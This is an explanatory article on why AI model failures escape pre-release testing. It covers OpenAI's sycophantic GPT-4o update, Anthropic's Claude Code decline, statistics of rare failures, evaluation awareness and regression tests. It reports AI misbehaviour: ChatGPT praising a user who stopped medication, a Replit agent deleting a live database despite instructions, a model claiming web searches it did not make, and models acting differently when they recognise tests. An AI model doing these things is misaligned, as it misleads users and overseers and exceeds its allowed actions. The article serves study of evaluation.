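Anthropic was slower to acknowledge the 2026 problems than its account suggests. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny had answered complaints by pointing to the lower effort setting. By Anthropic's dates, it had already fixed the caching bug on 10 April, but it didn't publish a full explanation until 23 April.

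The same article described speculation, some of it from competitors, that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose because it lacked computing power. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models. All three changes in 2026 were meant to reduce how much text Claude had to process or write, which saves both computing power and time. The published account doesn't make clear how much each motive mattered. The caching bug is unlikely to have been a secret attempt to save computing power, since it apparently increased the servers' work.

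A later case makes the general denial harder to rely on. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a safeguard into its new model, Claude Fable 5, that made some answers less effective with no notice to the user. It applied to work on developing advanced language models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company then apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Anyone investigating a decline in Claude's answers now also has to check whether a safeguard was active on the failed requests.

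## Why did OpenAI's tests pass a model that flattered its users?

Anthropic traced both declines in the quality of Claude's answers to software around the model, but OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was in the model itself. A new round of training made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. There was no bug for engineers to find, and the new version had done well in nearly every test before release.

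### Four days in April

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more dangerous answers. When a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

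By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday and a much fuller one on 2 May.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman had been receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological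 distress.

The April update therefore probably worsened an existing flaw. A company that compares each new version only with the previous one can miss a gradual drift, because each change may look small.

### How several good changes could produce a bad one

After training a model on a very large amount of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover several qualities, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

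The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business idea, and the model can answer frankly or flatter. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.60. A signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.40 and 0.90. One change gives the ratings signal a tenth of the total weight. A second, unrelated change lowers the frank answer's primary score to 0.65.

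| Changes in the update | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.670 | 0.630 |
| Other change only | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| Both | 0.625 | 0.630 |

The frank answer still scores higher after either change alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and training rewards it whenever a similar question comes up. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would approve both.

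Ratings from users are an especially risky signal. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who give a thumbs-up are always judging answers to their own prompts, and someone who is proud of a business plan is not a neutral judge of it. Lambert guesses that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the ratings, and that this model gave high scores too easily.

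*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with another team's production chatbot. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained to predict the clicks learned to score flattery highly. It also scored long answers above clarifying questions. The team stopped using these predictions as a direct reward.

But feedback may not be the whole cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in several families of open models. In every family, the tendency to validate the user jumped at supervised fine-tuning, which involves no ratings from users. Those models aren't GPT-4o, but the result is a reason to suspect the update's other changes too.

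### What OpenAI published as evidence

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more firmly that OpenAI's teams had examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

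OpenAI published no experiment to support either account. The obvious experiment would be to repeat the training without the thumbs signal, keep everything else the same and measure how often each model flatters. This takes far more computing power than removing a line from a system prompt. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate models with slightly different recipes, so OpenAI may already have had models to compare.

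Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed its benchmarks for releasing a model or the technical details of its fixes, and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. It also quoted Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's fuller account doesn't list the system message among the suspected causes. If McLaughlin was right, the Sunday change to the system message may have removed part of the cause as well as some of the symptoms.

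### What each test showed

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | They mostly covered malicious users |
| A/B test | Users preferred the new version and came back more often | People tend to like flattery |
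| Expert testers | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight |

The A/B test shared a bias with the training, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that users liked and then tested whether users liked the model. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether the answers were honest. OpenAI also tested a handful of candidates and released the one that did best, known internally as HH. Choosing the most popular of several versions may well mean choosing the one that flatters most.

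OpenAI knew about sycophancy in general. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, included a rule against it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made any of that research part of its release process.

Accounts differ on what the expert testers reported. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, not just vague unease.

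### A missing test and an overruled warning

Nobody measured sycophancy, and the testers who noticed something wrong could not stop the release. These failures need different remedies. A sycophancy test might have stopped this update even if managers had ignored the testers. A rule letting testers' doubts delay a release could have stopped it without such a test, and might also stop a future update with some other fault.

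Willison considers the second failure the bigger one. Lambert is more sympathetic to OpenAI. He estimates that it had something like hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good, and points out that AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. But good scores in mathematics and coding, however many there are, don't show whether a model flatters its users. The A/B test was relevant, but a flattering model would also have done well in it. The testers' impressions were therefore almost the only useful evidence OpenAI had.

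The case for a veto also depends on how often testers are wrong. OpenAI hasn't reported how many earlier versions felt odd to testers but turned out fine, and Lambert describes odd models as common. If testers have doubts about every second version, a veto would block half of them. A short delay to find out what bothers the testers would be less disruptive. If they say the model praises everything, an engineer can write 50 bad business plans and count how many it praises.

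### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. That change alone would leave the company without a test for the next problem that nobody had thought of.

Some of OpenAI's other promises deal with this better. It said it would block a release over problems of behaviour or personality even when the A/B results were good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers to try some models early, and better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. Those tests can catch faults that break a written rule, as sycophancy did, but OpenAI has to rely on testers and volunteers to find faults that no rule covers.

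OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. The change may help, although some people stay satisfied with a flattering model for a long time. Commercial pressure also continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

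### Whether ChatGPT flatters less

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. The company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users, but OpenAI didn't give the actual rates. A model trained against one measure of flattery may learn to flatter in ways that the measure misses, so results from outside the company are important.

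Evidence on whether newer models are less sycophantic is mixed. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, compared how models respond to a user with delusional beliefs. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that GPT-5.2 did substantially better than GPT-4o in this study, and that the research organisation Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. On everyday flattery, however, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and that models from across the industry had not become less sycophantic since 2024.

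*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in longer conversations and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but also made them colder. GPT-6 Astra's rate of coldness failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A company that tests only for sycophancy could therefore make its model too cold without noticing.

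Tests run through the API may not show what ChatGPT's users see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found large differences between the API and the chat interface.

### A fondness for goblins

OpenAI's models later picked up another habit that nobody had thought to test for. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains that it checked because of user complaints and a safety researcher's own observations.

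OpenAI's investigation into ChatGPT's mentions of goblins produced much better evidence than its investigation into flattery. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per answer of the rest. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without such creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

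This didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality. It concluded that the habit had spread, probably in part because later fine-tuning used the model's own answers as examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and added an instruction to suppress them.

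The references to goblins were mostly harmless, but they spread much as critics of fault-by-fault testing would expect, as an unintended effect of a reward. People found the effect because the word "goblin" was easy to notice and count. A slight increase in agreement with users would be harder to spot.

### A bad score and a good online test

Sycophancy remained a concern in 2026. In May, four weeks after releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI replaced it with a version that a research lead described as better on sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, has no section on sycophancy. It does report tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which OpenAI began publishing in October 2025.

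The same system card describes another conflict between test results. In long simulated conversations about self-harm that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the safety rules, compared with 3.3% of its predecessor's. OpenAI saw no such increase in online tests with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead because an online test had gone well. It had better grounds this time, because the test measured harmful answers as well as user satisfaction. But conversations about self-harm make up a small share of traffic, so a small trial could miss even a threefold increase, and OpenAI didn't say how many such conversations the trial included.

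## Why do tests miss flaws that appear in use?

OpenAI could explain its release of a model that flattered users largely from its own records. The reason tests missed a flaw is usually less obvious, and investigators have to run experiments on the tests. These experiments require the test questions, harness, scoring rules and stored answers as they were on the day of release.

### A procedure for explaining a missed test

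The advice firm's assistant told some clients with fixed-term accounts that they could withdraw early for free, and an expired promotional page was the trigger. Suppose the assistant had passed a test of 1,000 client questions before release. The firm can find out why in three steps:

1. Look for similar inputs in the test set. The firm should search for whatever the ablation showed to be necessary, which here is the promotional page in the context. Searching by topic could mislead it, because the set may contain 40 questions about withdrawals and none that retrieved the page.
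2. Look for a failed test that someone overruled. The firm reads the results and testers' comments from before the release, including those from tests that had no power to block it. If it finds a warning there, it has to change how it decides on releases, and more tests of the same kind won't help.
3. Run the failing input through the old test set-up. The firm sends the client's request through the test version of the system 200 times and scores the answers by the old rules. In production conditions, the request failed 7% of the time.

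The third step separates three explanations:

| Result in the old set-up | Likely reason for the pass | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| About 7% wrong, and the scorer marks them wrong | Luck, or no similar input in the set | Count the similar inputs and calculate the chance that all would pass |
| About 7% wrong, but the scorer marks them right | Scoring error | Have people mark the stored answers again without seeing the old scores |
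| Wrong much less often, or never | The tested system differed from the released one | Swap in one production part at a time until the error returns |

If three test questions retrieved the page and the firm asked each of them once, all three would pass about 80% of the time (0.93³). In that case, the test's only problem was that it was too small.

More than one explanation can apply. A firm with a faulty scorer and an unrealistic harness has to fix both before it can trust a new test.

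### Inputs that the tests left out

Investigating one failure reveals one kind of input that was missing from the tests. To find other gaps, a company can compare its tests with failures elsewhere. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides a catalogue for this purpose, with 487 records of AI agent incidents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation, and labels for how the incident began, what kind of product it involved and whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

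The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them had real consequences. One record describes a programming agent on Replit that reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to audit InjecAgent, a test of how agents respond to prompt injection. InjecAgent combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, and in every case the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's reply. The registry lists twelve attack surfaces, the kinds of product in which a failure can start. InjecAgent's cases covered three of them, with 434 cases matching office assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 programming agents. None matched the registry's failures that involved no attacker, so an agent could get a perfect score and still delete a database during ordinary use.

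InjecAgent's designers built it to test injection, so the audit shows the limits of a good score more than a fault in the test. The count of three surfaces involves some judgement, because InjecAgent runs on a generic harness and Kumar and colleagues had to decide which products its tools resemble.

Kumar and colleagues caution that the registry samples what people publish rather than what agents do, so it can't give a failure rate, rank vendors or show whether a safeguard works. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involve real harm, but that share rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out. They searched in English. The second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so the study couldn't measure how often two independent reviewers would agree. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A gap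 in the comparison is still a good reason to write a test, but the number of records in the gap doesn't show how urgent that test is.

Tests can also go out of date as people find new uses for a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an OpenAI method that tests an unreleased model on real conversations. They cut recent ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message, have the model write the next answer, and count the bad answers. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent conversations, and by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI reports that the WildChat predictions were worst where current use had moved furthest from those chats, especially for technical work and agents.

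### Failures too rare to appear

A test can contain the right kind of input and still miss a rare failure. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size). At that rate, a system handling 10 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times daily.

A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would cause about 1,000 failures a day on the same service. The chance that 1,000 tests reveal it at least once is

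1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

A company would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Replaying real conversations can reveal rarer flaws, but the number replayed still limits which ones appear. Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

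These calculations treat each request as a single event, so they don't show whether a failure is rare because few inputs cause it or because an input causes it only occasionally. Most tests ask each question once, so they often miss the occasional failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests that the models should refuse. With one answer per request at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at a normal temperature, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

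An automatic judge marked these answers, so some of the increase may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests when it marked answers from the model Olmo-3-7B, so its false alarm rate was probably much lower than one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also had a model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The chance of a harmful answer often differed between wordings by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. One safe answer to one wording of a request is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer other wordings safely.

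Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes too much computing power for most tests. Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called *importance sampling*. They make the model misbehave more often by adding a pattern associated with harmful answers to its internal activity. They sample from this altered model and give each harmful answer *x* the weight

p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write *x* and q(x) is the probability that the altered one would. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the answers is an estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 would contain no failure at all about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a firm that rents a closed model can't use it.

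### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A model can pass on a test prompt and still come close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in a small test to predict failures among far more prompts. They estimate the probability *p* that the model gives the bad answer to each test prompt, even if it never did so in the test. They then work out how the highest values of *p* should rise as the number of prompts grows.

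The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each *p* to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as *p* rises. For high scores in the Gumbel pattern, the share of prompts that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

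log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

An invented example shows what this means for *p*. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶, and the single worst prompt has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

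| Number of prompts | Expected *p* of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

The test would almost certainly have produced no failures, but the forecast is that a large enough service will receive a prompt that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts written to get Claude models to reveal facts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 prompts to predict the result for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

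The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling answers. In a smaller trial that did sample answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

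*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast: that the line stays straight up to the scale of real use, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second assumption easily fails. A kind of prompt that makes up one request in 5,000 will be absent from 82% of random tests with 1,000 prompts, but a service with 10 million requests a day will receive it about 2,000 times a day. If the model responds to it differently from everything in the test, no line through the other scores can predict the result.

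Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors with toxic prompts from real users. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training the model itself so that its rare failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

Investigators can also apply the method to an old test set after a failure. If the highest scores already pointed to failures at the scale of real use, the company could have foreseen the problem. If they didn't, the prompt that caused the failure may well be of a kind the test set didn't include.

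### Small changes in a noisy score

Many faults make a system slightly worse without causing an obvious error. A test then has to distinguish a real fall in the score from chance. If the old version completes 60% of tasks and the new one 57%, the number of tasks each version has to attempt is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall, known as its *power*. With only 500 tasks per version, the test would detect the fall about 16% of the time, and the worse version would score higher in about one run in six.

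Giving both versions the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because some tasks are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for tests that compare two versions task by task:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference the test should detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the versions varies from task to task. The two σ² terms measure the randomness in each version's answers, and each *K* is the number of answers per task. Suppose each version answers every task once, and the old version alone succeeds on 9% of tasks and the new version alone on 6%. The difference is still 3 points, but about 1,300 tasks are enough to detect it.

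Repeating each task also lets a test detect smaller differences. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each question is answered ten times instead of once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging many answers to each question can make a test several times more sensitive.

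Related questions can make a test look more precise than it is. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language is more likely to fail it in the others. Miller found that the margin of error was almost twice what one would calculate by treating the questions as independent.

People often read too much into small differences in test scores. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the differences between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant. "No significant change" in a release report may only mean that the test was too small to detect one, so an investigator should calculate how large a fall the old test could have detected.

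The problem is worse when a fault affects only a few requests. If 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic misrouted at first, do 20 points worse, the average falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points

In a test of 1,000 tasks, about eight would go to the wrong servers, causing one or two extra failures. With a baseline success rate of 60%, the company would need to test each version on about 1.5 million tasks to detect a drop that small.

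But if engineers compare the affected tasks with the others, the difference is the full 20 points, and about 95 tasks in each group are enough to detect it. So it helps to record which server, region and harness version handled each test, and to report scores for each group as well as the average. This works only if the tests go through the same routing as real requests, because tests sent straight to one healthy server would include no affected tasks.

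### Bad answers with good scores

A poor scorer makes a test weaker than its size suggests. If 1% of answers are wrong, a test of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain several wrong ones. But if the scorer detects only one in five wrong answers, the chance that it detects none is 0.998^1000, or about 14%.

That calculation assumes the scorer misses errors at random. A scorer can also miss one kind of error every time, and then no number of tests will reveal it. For example, if the advice firm checked answers about early withdrawals by looking for the words "2% fee", the wrong answer "You won't pay the usual 2% fee" would pass.

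Teams tend to look closely at the answers a test marks as failures because they want to know what went wrong. They also have to read a random sample of the passes to find flawed answers that the test missed.

### Differences between the tested system and the released one

The same model can behave differently in another harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models given safety tests directly with the same models inside several kinds of harness. There was one additional failure for every 14 cases in which a harness relayed the test's instructions. A company that tests only the bare model would miss those failures, even with a large and well-chosen test set.

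The simulations by Williams and colleagues show how to separate a difference in the system from a difference in the inputs. After the release of GPT-5.4, they compared three rates for each kind of bad behaviour:

| Where GPT-5.4 answered | Conversations it answered |
|---|---|
| Production | Its own users' conversations |
| Test environment | Its own users' conversations |
| Test environment | Conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2 |

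The first two rates involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so a gap between them points to the test environment. The last two involve the same model and environment, so a gap between them points to a change in what people were asking.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that gap came from the test environment; with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the answers, which they have since fixed.

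The result suggests that investigators should check the test environment before assuming users have changed. It comes from one model at one company, though, and the inputs may matter more when a product gains new abilities that people start using in new ways.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with the right model and harness may look different from real use, and models are good at telling the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was ranked as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

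Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of production conversations. Its reasoning text suggests it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Simulations that reused real conversations looked much more like production.

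A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check its work. It may also behave worse because it assumes its actions have no real consequences, as Claude did in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. But recognising a test doesn't have to change behaviour, and the evidence on how often it does is mixed.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

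Reading a model's reasoning text is not enough to tell whether it distinguished a particular test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it studied, so a model may register the difference without writing about it.

A more direct check is to compare responses to two prompts with the same meaning, one that resembles a test and one that resembles real use, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends. The paper found that this framing shifts safety behaviour, but that the effect depends on the clues used and on who judges the answers.

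The advice firm could take a test question from "Client A", replace that label with a realistic name, and add a few typing errors and some earlier conversation. If the assistant never gives the wrong answer to the original but gives it 7% of the time to the realistic version, it may have recognised the original as a test. The typing errors or the longer context could also have caused the wrong answers, so the firm should make these changes one at a time.

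## How does a finding become a test that catches the next failure?

Once the advice firm knows what caused a failure and why its tests missed it, the firm can turn the failed request into a regression test. Anthropic suggests that a team without tests start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which is enough to reveal large changes. In an online course, Anthropic advises the team responsible for each production incident to write a test for it and keep that test permanently.

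### From a failed request to a test

Suppose the firm has responded to the expired promotional page by changing the harness to print an expiry date on each passage and telling the model to ignore expired offers. It builds the test in four steps:

1. Shrink the input. Delta debugging cuts the request down to the question, the account details, the promotional page and the fee schedule.
2. Remove personal data. The firm replaces the client's name, balance and account number with invented ones of the same kind, because blanks could change the model's answer.
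3. Write variants. Each keeps an expired offer that contradicts the fee schedule, but changes the product, the wording of the advertisement and the client's question.
4. Define failure. Anthropic's standard is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on an answer.

After each of the first two steps, the firm reruns the request on the old version. If the rate of wrong answers falls below about 7%, the firm has removed something the failure depends on.

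The finished test might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "expired-offer-01",
  "store": ["fee schedule", "offer, expired 2025-12-31"],
  "account": "fixed term, ends 2027-06-01",
  "question": "Can I take my savings out early?",
  "wrong_if": "says or implies that no fee applies",
  "runs": 100,
  "max_wrong": 1
}
```

The test has to run through the whole system, with its own small retrieval store. If the firm sent the old stored context straight to the model, the new expiry dates would be missing and the test would keep failing after the repair. If the firm used the production store, even the faulty version of the system would pass, because someone has since deleted the page from that store.

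A second test should use an account that does allow free withdrawals. Otherwise an assistant that warned everyone about a fee would get a perfect score. Anthropic had this problem when it tested web search in Claude, and had to include questions the model should answer without searching.

The scorer needs a test too. Anthropic recommends writing a correct answer for each task and checking that the scorer accepts it. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the scorer rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

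### How many wrong answers to allow

For a failure that happens only sometimes, the firm has to choose how many times to run the test and how many wrong answers to accept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 runs, with a pass mark of 100% for safety-critical tasks and 80% for a task that should succeed 90% of the time. Even a 100% pass mark is too weak here if the firm runs the test only 10 times, because the faulty assistant would pass almost half the time.

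With 100 runs, the chance of passing depends on the true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing if no wrong answers are allowed | Chance of passing if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the old fault) | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1% (a partial repair) | 37% | 74% |
| 0.1% (a good repair) | 90% | 99.5% |

If the firm allows one wrong answer, the test almost always catches the old fault and rarely blocks a good repair. But it usually passes a partial repair, so a firm that could not accept a 1% failure rate would need more runs.

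*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true success rate could still be about 79%, so the result is inconclusive and the test needs more runs. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, it passes. The pass mark must also be high enough to catch the fault. The firm's faulty assistant was right 93% of the time, so it would pass an 85% test given enough runs.

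Repeated runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that 50 tests with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if each run uses $5 to $15 of computing. Checking the evidence after every run and stopping once it is clear enough reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

### Checking the test against the old fault

A new test is useful only if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. The firm therefore has to keep the old harness and system prompt, and run both versions with the same model. With 100 runs each, it should see about seven wrong answers from the old version and almost none from the new one. With 20 runs each, the old version would give no wrong answers about 23% of the time, so the two could look the same. Anthropic did the first half of this check when it reran its code reviewer on the change that had caused Claude Code's caching bug.

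Meta automates a similar check for tests of programming agents. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta takes real requests from its programmers, along with the code that people later approved, then removes that code and keeps only tests that fail without it. The first runs often fail because the test machine isn't ready, so Meta runs each test three times and counts only the third result. One counted result is enough for ordinary code that behaves the same way each time, but the advice firm would learn almost nothing from it about a 7% fault.

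### Passing the old cases and failing new ones

The main objection to such tests is that they lead a company to fix only the last failure. If the firm's engineers added "Ignore the spring savings offer" to the system prompt, the assistant would pass the original test but still treat the next expired advertisement as current.

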